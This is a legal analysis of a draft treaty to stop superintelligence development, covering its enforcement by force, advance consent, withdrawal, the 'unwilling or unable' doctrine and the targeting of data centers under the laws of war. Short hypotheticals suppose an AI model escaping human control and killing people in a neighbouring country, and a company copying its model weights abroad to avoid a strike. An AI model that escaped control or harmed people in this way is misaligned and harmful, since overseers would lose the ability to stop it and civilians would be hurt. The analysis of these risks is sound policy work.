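A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which the suspect must provide within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before attacking. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

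### Why the draft states the threat openly

Similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences of cheating. They particularly want to deter governments that wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. Stating the threat also lets the drafters limit the use of force, for example by banning annexation.

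The precedents cited for Article XII include the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that governments sometimes use force or sanctions against weapons programs, but none of the attackers relied on a treaty in which the target had agreed to be attacked.

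### States that withdraw

Under Article XV, a party may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is working toward ASI.

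Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb. But the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. The treaty's remaining members did not gain any right to attack the country.

The draft's commentary also mentions ways to discourage withdrawal without bombing. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or require chips to get regular approval from several governments to keep running. A state that had accepted such a switch could hardly call its use an armed attack, so these methods would probably raise fewer legal problems than a missile strike.

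### The rules on consent

There is little doubt that a government can invite foreign forces onto its territory. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022) calls it uncontested that consent can justify a cross-border military operation, but adds that the conditions need closer study. It is less clear whether a state can consent years in advance to an attack that its government opposes when it happens.

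Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. An AI agreement therefore cannot override the ban on force in Article 2(4).

Article 53 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* voids any treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm when states concluded it. Under Article 44, states cannot save such a treaty by removing the offending clause. If Article XII conflicted with a peremptory norm, the whole agreement could be void, including its limits on training and its inspections. The drafters could reduce this risk by putting Protective Actions in a separate treaty.

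Under Article 20 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that validly consents to "a given act" by another state cannot complain that the act wronged it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. But under Article 26, consent, like the other excuses in the same chapter, cannot justify breaching a peremptory norm. If the ban on force is such a norm and consent is only an excuse for breaking it, even an ordinary invitation to foreign troops could not make their use of force lawful.

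### The argument that advance consent is enough

Most lawyers avoid this result by treating force used with the host state's consent as outside the ban. Corten, in *Intervention by Invitation*, explains that Article 2(4) prohibits military operations by one state against another, and an operation the host state has accepted is not against that state. On this reading, there is no breach to excuse and no conflict with Article 103 or a peremptory norm.

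*Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2023) extends this reasoning to consent given in a treaty. A treaty binds the state, not only the government that signed it, so a later government cannot cancel the consent just by objecting. A state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts such a commitment, and if it regrets doing so, it can leave through the treaty's own procedure.

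The best argument from supporters of advance consent is practical. A treaty clause allowing intervention against a government that commits atrocities would be pointless if that government had to agree again at the time, because it would refuse. A government secretly building superintelligence would also refuse to consent to a strike.

They also point out that the Security Council's power to authorize force comes from a treaty, the UN Charter. Finally, they take the minority view that the ban on force is not a peremptory norm. Their case does not depend on this view, since they think the ban does not cover force that a state has consented to.

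Treaties allowing intervention long predate the Charter. In *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, Kareklas (2022) cites a 1903 treaty in which Cuba agreed that the United States could intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain an adequate government. The two countries dropped the clause in 1934. Such treaties show that states once accepted advance consent, but they date from a time when international law restricted war far less.

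### The argument that consent must be current

Corten accepts that consent can make force lawful but thinks it must exist when the force is used. On this view, a raid is force against a state if its government opposes the raid at the time, whatever an earlier government signed. This is convincing at least when the state's air defenses are firing at the bombers.

Giorgio Gaja, an Italian lawyer who reported to the UN's International Law Commission, made a related objection in 2006. He wrote that a state may consent to a specific intervention but cannot give another state a general permission to intervene "on its own initiative", because that would conflict with a peremptory norm. Article XII gives almost exactly this permission, since any party can attack once it decides by itself that the evidence is credible.

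The Institute of International Law's *Military assistance on request* (2011), a resolution by a leading association of international lawyers, takes a similar position. It requires a fresh request for each operation even if a treaty already provides for military assistance, and it lets the requesting state withdraw consent at any time. However, the resolution was written for governments seeking help with riots, terrorism or other unrest short of civil war, not for attacks on a government's own facilities. Consent to such attacks should presumably be at least as easy to withdraw.

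The two sides also disagree about how a state can withdraw its consent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had withdrawn its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops. Buchan and Tsagourias infer from the case that a state can withdraw informal consent informally, but must follow the treaty's procedure if it consented by treaty. Erika de Wet, whom they quote, concludes that customary law lets a state withdraw consent to force at any time.

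If a party were caught breaking the AI agreement, the lawfulness of a strike would depend on which view is right. If de Wet is right, the party's government could revoke its consent immediately. It would still be violating the limit on training, but the other parties could no longer rely on its consent to justify bombing it. If Buchan and Tsagourias are right, the consent would last at least through the 12-month notice period. Even on their view, it probably would not last longer, because they defend open-ended consent partly on the ground that a state can always leave. Article XV, however, would keep a state exposed to attack after it had left.

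### Cyprus

The Treaty of Guarantee of August 1960 is the best-known test of advance consent. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of the new Republic of Cyprus, which was also a party. If someone breached the treaty, the guarantors had to consult each other. If they could not act together, each reserved a right to "take action" alone, but only to restore the situation the treaty had created.

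On July 15, 1974, the military government of Greece engineered a coup against the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London two days later to ask Britain to act jointly with Turkey, but Britain declined. Turkey invaded on July 20. Ecevit said that Turkey was "fulfilling her legal responsibility" as a guarantor.

The treaty did not specify whether "action" included military action. Kareklas reports, citing a historian's interviews with the Greek negotiators, that Turkey wanted to include the word "military". Greece objected that the UN Charter prohibited such action without Security Council approval, so the negotiators settled on wording that each side could interpret in its own way. Article XII is much clearer because it expressly mentions military action.

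On the day of the invasion, the Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention that violated Cyprus's sovereignty. It did not declare the treaty invalid, and in the same resolution it expressed concern about restoring the constitutional order that the treaty guaranteed. On July 29, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe went further in Turkey's favor by describing the invasion as the exercise of a treaty right. Support for that view faded after Turkey launched a second offensive in August.

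Cyprus has argued that the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee was imposed on it and is void. A legal opinion published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs concedes that the ban on force is a peremptory norm today, but argues that the Vienna Convention is not retroactive and that lawyers in 1960 still disputed whether peremptory norms existed. It adds that the guarantors and the Security Council have continued to rely on the treaty. Members of a new AI agreement could not use the argument about dates, because they would be signing long after states had recognized peremptory norms.

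The Cyprus case therefore does not settle whether advance consent is valid, but it shows how a state might misuse it. The treaty permitted action only to restore the previous order, and it prohibited the guarantors from promoting partition. Turkish troops stayed anyway, and the island is still divided. Article XII's bans on annexation and regime change would be just as hard to enforce against a powerful state whose troops were already in the country.

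### The African Union and ECOWAS

African states have since written clearer clauses. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The Union's Assembly must approve each intervention. Under a 1999 protocol of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the Mediation and Security Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to authorize intervention in several situations, including the overthrow of an elected government.

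Neither organization has relied on these clauses with much confidence. In December 2015 the African Union's Peace and Security Council told Burundi to accept a force to protect civilians or face intervention under Article 4(h). Burundi refused, and the Union backed down the following month.

In January 2017, ECOWAS sent 7,000 troops into The Gambia, where President Yahya Jammeh had lost an election and refused to step down. The troops entered hours after the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office in neighboring Senegal. Senegal justified the operation by citing Barrow's request for help, not the 1999 protocol.

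In *More Stick and Less Carrot*, Niyo (2025) reads both cases as evidence that organizations seek fresh consent even when a treaty already provides it. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that it was doubtful whether the situation in Burundi was grave enough for Article 4(h), and that few states objected to the threat on legal grounds. They also note that governments may mention consent for political reasons. Both explanations are plausible, so the cases only modestly support a rule that consent must be current.

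A coup in Niger tested the ECOWAS protocol more directly. After soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, ECOWAS gave them a week to reinstate him or face possible military action, but it did not invade when the deadline passed. Niyo asks whether the soldiers could revoke consent that Niger had given precisely to prevent coups, and suggests restricting revocation in such cases, at least temporarily. A coalition enforcing an AI treaty could make the same argument about a government that revoked its consent in order to finish building superintelligence.

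The Niger crisis also casts doubt on Article XII's promise not to retaliate. Burkina Faso and Mali were members of ECOWAS, which had a treaty clause permitting force, but they still warned that they would treat an intervention in Niger as a declaration of war against them.

Even if the African clauses are valid, they are only a partial precedent for the AI draft. Both require a collective decision before anyone uses force, and Buchan and Tsagourias rely on members having accepted the judgment of a common institution. Article XII lets one state attack first and has the council review the attack later. The drafters could strengthen their legal position by requiring the council's approval beforehand, but the United States and China could then protect their own projects, and the council might decide too late.

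### States that never join

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent, and Yudkowsky conceded much the same point in the 2023 dispute over his TIME article. Article XII's statement that a non-party may be acting "in violation of" the agreement therefore makes little legal sense.

The promise not to retaliate does not bind a non-party either. If the coalition unlawfully bombed a non-party's data center, that state could defend itself and ask other states for help. The members' agreement not to call the attack aggression would not make it lawful, and might breach their duty not to recognize the results of aggression.

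Scher and colleagues try to fill this gap with Article XII's opening appeal to self-defense. But treaty members cannot expand their rights against non-members by declaring that they have them. The declaration cannot turn building superintelligence into an imminent armed attack, and if it already amounts to one, Article 51 of the UN Charter permits a response even without the AI agreement. The draft also applies the word "imminently" to the start of AI development, whereas the test in the law of self-defense is whether an attack is imminent.

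The declaration could still have some value as evidence of how states understand Article 51. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country. If 180 governments formally stated that building superintelligence threatens them all and may justify self-defense, lawyers would have to take that seriously. A similar statement by 20 governments would carry much less weight. Even near-universal support would take time to change a peremptory norm, which under Article 53 only a new norm of the same rank can modify.

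A coalition like this would have a better option in the Security Council. With the United States and China on the same side, it would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. A resolution authorizing force would apply to non-parties and withdrawn states whether or not they had consented. Article XII lists an appeal to the Council, along with visa bans, among the steps to try before using force. Of these steps, only the appeal could make it lawful to strike a non-party that is not about to attack anyone.

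## Private AI projects in states that are unwilling or unable to stop them

Companies run most of the largest AI projects, so a forbidden data center might belong to a private firm in a country that had never consented to strikes. States that wanted to stop the firm could invoke the doctrine that a state may use force against a private group on another state's territory, without permission, if the host state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Governments have used this doctrine mainly against terrorists and rebels.

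### How the doctrine works

The leading modern account of the doctrine is *Unwilling or Unable* (2012), by the American international lawyer Ashley Deeks. Deeks traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, which allowed a country at war to act against enemy forces on neutral territory if the neutral state failed to stop them. Deeks also lists 39 cases, over almost two centuries, in which one state used force on a second state's territory without its consent because of attacks that came mostly or entirely from someone other than the second state.

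Deeks treats the "unwilling or unable" doctrine as part of the requirement that self-defense be necessary. A state that has suffered an armed attack by a private group must consider whether it needs to use force against the group, and whether the host state could deal with the group instead. If the host is willing and able, outside force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. The doctrine helps to determine where a state may defend itself, but it cannot create a right of self-defense. Deeks assumes that the group has carried out an armed attack and is ready to carry out more.

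The best-known official use of the doctrine is the United States' *Letter dated 23 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014), in which Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, justified airstrikes in Syria on the Islamic State (ISIL). ISIL was attacking Iraq from Syrian territory, and Iraq had asked for help. Power wrote that states may defend themselves when the host government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for such attacks".

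### Which states accept it

Blum and Goldberg (2022) note in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* that opponents think the doctrine has no place in existing international law. Governments are divided. Terranova (2023) cites a survey in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* that found ten explicit supporters: Australia, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey and the United States. But Russia, which invoked the doctrine in 2002 against Chechen rebels in Georgia, argued in 2014 that strikes in Syria needed Syrian consent or Security Council approval.

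In February 2021 Mexico convened an informal meeting of the Council on the subject. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) counts nine states that claimed a broad right at the meeting to use force against private groups abroad, including Australia, Britain, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States. The United States bombed Iraqi militias in Syria the next day. Brazil, China, Mexico and Sri Lanka rejected any use of force against such groups without the host state's consent. Austria would allow it where the host had completely lost control of the territory. India listed three conditions, including active support for the attacks by the host, and probably meant that all three must be met. Mexico (2021), which chaired the meeting, concluded that there was "no common view".

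In a position paper, Mexico (2025) argues that self-defense against a private group is lawful only if the group's conduct is attributable to a state, and that the "unwilling or unable" doctrine can be applied arbitrarily, especially against weaker countries. Mexico also argues that other governments' silence does not amount to acceptance, because self-defense reports to the Security Council are hard to find and many delegations lack the staff to look for them. *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope, 2018) likewise finds that the doctrine lacks consistent and widespread support.

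The United States and China, which would lead the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, disagree about the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. The United States endorses it, while China said in 2021 that force against private groups "shall be subject to the consent of the state concerned". To join a strike on a company in an unwilling country, China would have to abandon that position or find another legal basis.

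### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has been cautious about self-defense against private groups. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's construction of a wall in the West Bank, it said that Article 51 recognizes self-defense "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State". This seems to exclude attacks by private groups, but a brief in JUSTICE calls the passage ambiguous. The Court also noted that Israel controlled the territory the attacks came from, so the opinion does not clearly settle what a state may do about a group in a foreign country.

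A year later, in the ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda claimed that it had fought in Congo in self-defense from September 1998 to July 1999. The Court ruled against Uganda by 16 votes to 1, according to New Vision's *ICJ Judgement on Uganda-DRC case* (2005). It found that the rebel attacks Uganda complained of were not attributable to Congo. But as Deeks notes, the judges said they had "no need to respond" to the question of whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Mexico cites both rulings as proof that force against such groups is illegal without consent or Council approval, but the Court did not go that far.

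### How a company differs from an armed group

Even if the "unwilling or unable" doctrine is good law, supporters such as Australia, Britain and the Netherlands still require an actual or imminent attack, and a company that is only training a model has attacked no one. Deeks defines a nonstate actor as any private entity able to carry out an armed attack, which could include a company, but that ability alone doesn't meet the requirement. Mexico warns that the term "non-state actors" is so open-ended that states could use it to present almost any group as a threat. They could easily do this to an AI company with an unpopular safety record.

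In the American view, a state need not reassess whether an attack is imminent while hostilities continue. If a company's AI agent had once caused enough damage abroad to count as an armed attack by the company, this view might permit repeated strikes on the company.

The attacking state should also ask the host to act and give it time to respond. Deeks found that nearly every state that has publicly defended this kind of force said it had done so. The United States did not warn Pakistan before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden because it feared that a warning would compromise the mission. A coalition might similarly fear that a request would leak to the company, which could then copy its model to another country. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit internet connection could transmit in roughly half an hour. But early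 in a training run, the coalition would have little excuse for not asking, because there is no finished model to copy yet and the company cannot quickly move thousands of chips.

A host state's failure to act matters only if it is a failure to prevent attacks. A government that lets a company exceed a compute limit has not failed in this way. The company's work may be legal under local law. Unlike most terrorist camps, it probably also has the host's official approval, because a large data center normally needs planning permission and a grid connection.

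Finally, the attacker must confine its force to the group. A company's engineers are civilians, and the computers in its building may also serve local hospitals and banks. Disabling the host's air defenses before sending in bombers would be an attack on the host's own armed forces, which the doctrine does not obviously allow. Even a strike on an armed group can bring condemnation. The Organization of American States condemned Colombia in 2008 after it bombed a rebel camp just inside Ecuador, killing the second-in-command of the FARC, a guerrilla army that had fought the Colombian state for decades.

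### A host that never accepted the limits

Suppose a company is training a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Its site has 100,000 H100s, so the run will take about a month. The company has a government license and says the model will help design medicines. A coalition that has adopted the draft asks the host government to shut the site down.

The host state refuses to enforce the limit because it never joined the treaty and considers the company's safety precautions adequate. But nobody has yet asked it to stop an attack, so the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would not justify the coalition bombing the site over a disagreement about risk.

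Ohlin (2022) argues that an unwilling host state is culpable, and that this culpability justifies infringing its sovereignty. The argument is convincing when a government shelters people who are killing its neighbors' citizens. It is much weaker for a private AI project, because the host has broken no promise and may sincerely believe the model is safe.

The case would change if the model escaped and began killing people in a neighboring country while the host still refused to cut power to the site. Supporters of the doctrine might well accept a strike if they also accepted that an AI system's unplanned actions can be an armed attack. On the view China and Mexico have taken, the neighbor would still need the host's consent or a Security Council resolution.

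### A host that wants to act but cannot

If the host state has joined the treaty and wants the training stopped, but a militia paid by the company controls the province, the government can invite the coalition to intervene. The coalition then does not need the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to justify an operation that stays within the terms of the invitation.

Inability to act therefore matters mainly when the host state also refuses help or has no functioning government. Russia said at the 2021 meeting that if a host is doing all it can and is open to cooperation, other states must ask for its consent. It did not say what should happen if the host arbitrarily refused consent.

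Most governments could stop a very large site by disconnecting it from the public grid, which most such sites depend on. A government might have more trouble with small clusters hidden in ordinary buildings, or lack experts who could tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. It might also be poorer than the company running the project, since Stargate Abilene alone will cost more than many countries produce in a year.

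Ohlin argues that the justification for attacking a group in an unwilling state cannot extend to an unable state, because the unable state has done nothing culpable. This may create a rare true conflict of rights, in which the law favors neither side. Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, is less troubled by the host's innocence, noting that the law of state responsibility already has pleas, such as distress and necessity, that do not depend on prior wrongdoing by the other state.

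#### The effect on the poorest states

Terranova examines armed groups that use AI as a weapon, such as terrorists who send a swarm of semi-autonomous drones against crowds in another country. The equipment for such attacks is becoming cheap, while defenses remain expensive. The least developed countries, many of which still struggle to provide affordable broadband, would often be unable to stop a group operating from their territory. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would then expose them to foreign strikes much more often than richer states, through no fault of their own.

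Terranova therefore proposes dropping the word "unable". A state could use force only if the host refused both to deal with the threat and to accept help that was reasonably likely to work. But Terranova would let the state go further without approval if the help the host allowed proved insufficient. This exception restores much of the "unable" test, so the main practical change would be that the attacker had to offer help first.

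If states kept the "unable" test, Terranova would encourage the attacker to show that it could deal with the threat better than the host state could. This would be useful for AI, because a coalition that could bomb a data center but not reach copies of the project's model elsewhere would have trouble showing that.

The least developed countries host very few advanced data centers today. But a company trying to escape international limits would have a reason to choose a country too weak to enforce them, just as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax rules. The host country could then face strikes over a technology from which it had gained very little.

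### The duty to prevent harm to other states

A state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The ICJ stated this rule in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel that had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Although Britain did not prove that Albania had laid the mines, the Court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

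The duty to prevent harm binds even countries that reject the AI treaty, and it makes a host responsible for its own inaction even when the company's conduct is not attributable to it. The duty requires due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent the harm, but it does not require success. Detailed evidence of the danger from a coalition would make it harder for the host to plead ignorance later. But a host that inspected the company, required safety tests and stood ready to cut the power might well satisfy the duty while allowing training far above 10^24 FLOP.

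Lawyers whom Terranova cites also treat a host state's due diligence as evidence of whether it is able to act. They consider whether the state makes such attacks a crime, investigates them, and arrests, prosecutes or extradites the people responsible.

Breaching the duty does not by itself permit force, because poor supervision of a company is not an armed attack. Other states may use only peaceful remedies, such as demanding compensation or suspending trade benefits. The Corfu Channel case shows how strict this limit is. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, saying it needed the mines as evidence. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had broken its own duty.

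Deeks rejects a version of the doctrine that would allow force only where the host had failed to exercise due diligence, because a state would then have to endure attacks for as long as a weak host was trying its best to stop them. Deeks's own test might therefore allow a state to bomb a data center in a neighboring country if the company that owned it was attacking that state, even if the host had done everything it could. The test would not allow a strike on a negligent host whose companies had attacked nobody.

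## Data centers as targets under the laws of war

A state with a valid claim to self-defense, or with the Security Council's approval, would still have to choose targets that are lawful under international humanitarian law (IHL). Before 2026, lawyers could discuss attacks on commercial data centers only in theory. Between March and October of that year, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all carried out such attacks. None of them was trying to stop dangerous AI, but the same rules would apply to an enforcement strike.

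### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby drone strike apparently damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that the strikes caused fires and power cuts, and that people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iran's own data centers also came under attack. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit the state-run Bank Sepah's data center in Tehran, according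 to Georgia Tech.

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that on September 25 Russian forces damaged a center in a Kyiv office building, though its services kept running from backup sites. The next day they hit another, which had to shut down, interrupting several television channels. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* reports that 100,000 households had their internet disrupted. Russia's Defense Ministry said the centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian military. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought Russia was trying to weaken Ukraine's economy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*.

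Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers run by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Two shut down completely. One of these, at Sasovo, reportedly houses two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). The Ukrainian government described the strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks on similar targets (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026). People in dozens of Russian cities, and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, could not order taxis or use banking services (ABC News, *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure*, 2026). Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that the outages also affected airport websites and glucose monitors.

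### What makes a building a military objective

Under IHL, armed forces may attack only military objectives, and every other object is civilian. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

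An object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose, meaning its intended future use. Unlike a fighter jet, a commercial data center does not qualify by nature, though one inside a military base might qualify by location. Its status therefore usually depends on what its computers are doing or are intended to do.

A data center's contribution to military action need not be large. According to Just Security, a data center obviously contributes if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI. A center that holds only park rangers' personnel records does not. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not make Amazon's buildings in the Gulf targets, because the building under attack must itself serve the military. Michael Schmitt similarly argues in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*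 (2026) that if an army uses only one building at a site, the others remain civilian.

The advantage must be concrete and military. Damaging the enemy's economy or morale does not count, and neither does pressing its government to negotiate. The United States takes a broader view and holds that forces may also attack industries that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as an oil industry whose exports pay for weapons. Most states and commentators reject this because nearly every productive business helps finance a war.

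Lawyers also disagree about how backups, which are routine in cloud computing, affect the legality of a strike. If a military stores the same data in several places, destroying one copy might not offer the military advantage the law requires, according to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). UNIDIR holds that attackers must assess the advantage without regard to backups. Just Security considers the advantage definite but limited, so it could justify only a little civilian harm. The dispute probably matters less for a large training run, because few developers have 100,000 spare chips on which to continue it.

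#### Past training and future use

A data center does not become a lawful target merely because it once trained a model that an army now uses. The Intercept gives the example of Claude, which Anthropic built partly with 500,000 chips at an Amazon site in Indiana and which reportedly helped speed up American airstrikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that such a site could be a lawful target if it was currently training the model for military operations, for instance by improving how it classifies objects.

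Future use is more controversial. Schmitt requires reliable evidence that the enemy will use the building for military purposes, not just evidence that it could. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, take a broader view in the Lieber Institute's article. They argue that a contract for military use can be enough to show the enemy's intent, and that exceptionally powerful computers may qualify as targets because an army could run battlefield simulations on them. They reject any general presumption that data centers are targets, but their reading would put most frontier AI sites at risk in any war, since all of them have exceptionally powerful computers.

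### How the 2026 attacks measure up

Under the prevailing view, an attacker that doubts whether an object is military must treat it as civilian. The Pentagon's manual contains this presumption. An attacker therefore has to establish what a data center does before bombing it, which makes Iran's stated aim hard to defend.

No public evidence shows that any military was using the Amazon sites. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. An army might still run AI on nearby servers, because more distant ones respond more slowly. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the centers or was almost certain to use them. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are less cautious and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes.

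Russia's claim was the right kind because it described how the buildings were being used, but it would have to be true of each building separately. The ministry's online joke about a mandatory "digital detox" is not evidence that it had checked each one.

Retaliation would not justify Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, because Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need evidence that each of the three data centers was serving the Russian military. It had faced a similar problem since mid-July 2026, when it began striking warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries. By late August it had hit more than twenty of them, in a campaign that President Volodymyr Zelensky called "long-range sanctions". The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) counters that governments impose sanctions on companies, whereas the law of targeting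 applies to individual objects, so a company's importance to the enemy does not make all its buildings lawful targets.

This objection applies equally to limits on AI. An international body could declare a company noncompliant, much as the European Union can put one on a sanctions list, but the declaration would not turn the company's data centers into military objectives.

### Civilian servers in a military building

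The rule of proportionality in IHL prohibits even an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm, for example by choosing a different weapon.

Both rules are hard to apply to a dual-use data center, which serves soldiers and civilians at once. Most lawyers agree that military use of any part makes the whole building a military objective, but they disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts counts against an attack. Just Security reports that the United States and Israel do not count it, at least when an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. Under that view, an air force could destroy a hall of hospital servers to reach one rack of military ones, and the loss of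 the hospital servers would not weigh against the attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, holds that the attacker must weigh harm to the civilian parts and try to minimize it. If the attacker could hit the military section alone, or disable it with a cyber operation, it would have to do so. Schmitt goes further and argues that when an attacker can isolate the military section, the rest of the building is not a military objective at all.

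Moffet and Travers argue that bombs cannot single out particular servers, so bombing a shared data center risks being indiscriminate. They conclude that international humanitarian law generally prohibits attacks on data centers. That conclusion seems too broad, since they accept that a center inside a secure military area can be a lawful target.

These lawyers all count civilian deaths and injuries, including those of workers inside the building and, if the attacker could have foreseen it, the deaths of patients whose hospital loses its computer systems. They do not count inconvenience, so an attacker could ignore the frustration of people in Dubai who could not open their banking apps. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a computer service counts as damage in itself. An outage that affects glucose monitors could become more than an inconvenience if people with diabetes missed a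 warning.

Attackers will often be unable to predict these effects. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know everything their data centers support.

### Is data an object?

In September 2026 Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Servers are clearly objects, but whether data is an object is disputed. Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects only as objects that are not military objectives. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) points out that this definition does not help decide whether something intangible is an object.

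The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, reports a majority view among its experts that data does not count as an object because it is intangible. Israel's government agrees. France considers civilian content such as medical and bank records protected. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of international humanitarian law.

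Under the Israeli view, an attacker could disregard the permanent loss of a hospital's records unless it was likely to cause physical harm, whereas under the French view the loss itself would count. But treating data as an object could also create new targets. UNIDIR raises the possibility that military data could be a lawful target, which attackers might destroy by bombing the building that holds it. A trained AI model is also data, so a model that an army relied on might be a target wherever the army stored a copy.

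### Applying the test to an enforcement strike

Unlike the attacks of 2026, an enforcement strike would probably occur in peacetime. IHL would still apply, because the first missile would start an international armed conflict, as Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain did. From then on, each side's soldiers and bases would be lawful targets for the other.

A bigger difficulty is that the data center may have no connection with any army. Suppose a company is training a model to design medicines, and outside experts fear that the model will escape human control. The data center contributes nothing to military action, and preventing a catastrophe, though an enormous benefit, is not a military advantage in the sense of Article 52(2). The data center is therefore a civilian object, and attacking it would violate IHL. A Security Council resolution authorizing force against the host state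 would not by itself change that.

Advocates of strikes could reply that governments wrote this definition in 1977 for ordinary wars, without imagining a civilian product that might kill everyone. The definition does have an odd result, since it gives a reckless company more protection than a military laboratory doing less dangerous work. But if danger alone made a site a lawful target, states could also bomb one another's virology laboratories and chemical plants based on their own risk estimates.

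The center's status would change if the host's armed forces planned to use the model. With reliable evidence of such a plan, the center would resemble a factory with half-built missiles. The same evidence might also support a claim of self-defense if the armed forces planned to attack soon. Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement instead requires credible evidence that a project is pursuing superintelligence. That evidence would not satisfy Article 52(2) unless it also indicated a military use.

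#### A campus with three kinds of work

A hypothetical campus in a country at peace has three buildings. The north hall holds 100,000 chips and is training a forbidden model for a drug company, and a coalition wants to stop the training. The middle hall runs the computer systems of hospitals and banks. The army rents a tenth of the servers in the south hall to analyze satellite images, and ordinary businesses rent the rest.

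The coalition must assess each building separately. The north and middle halls are civilian objects, and only the south hall contributes to military action. The coalition could therefore lawfully attack the south hall at most, and that building has nothing to do with the forbidden model. Even that attack would have to offer a definite military advantage, and a coalition planning a single raid rather than a wider war would gain little by interrupting the army's image analysis.

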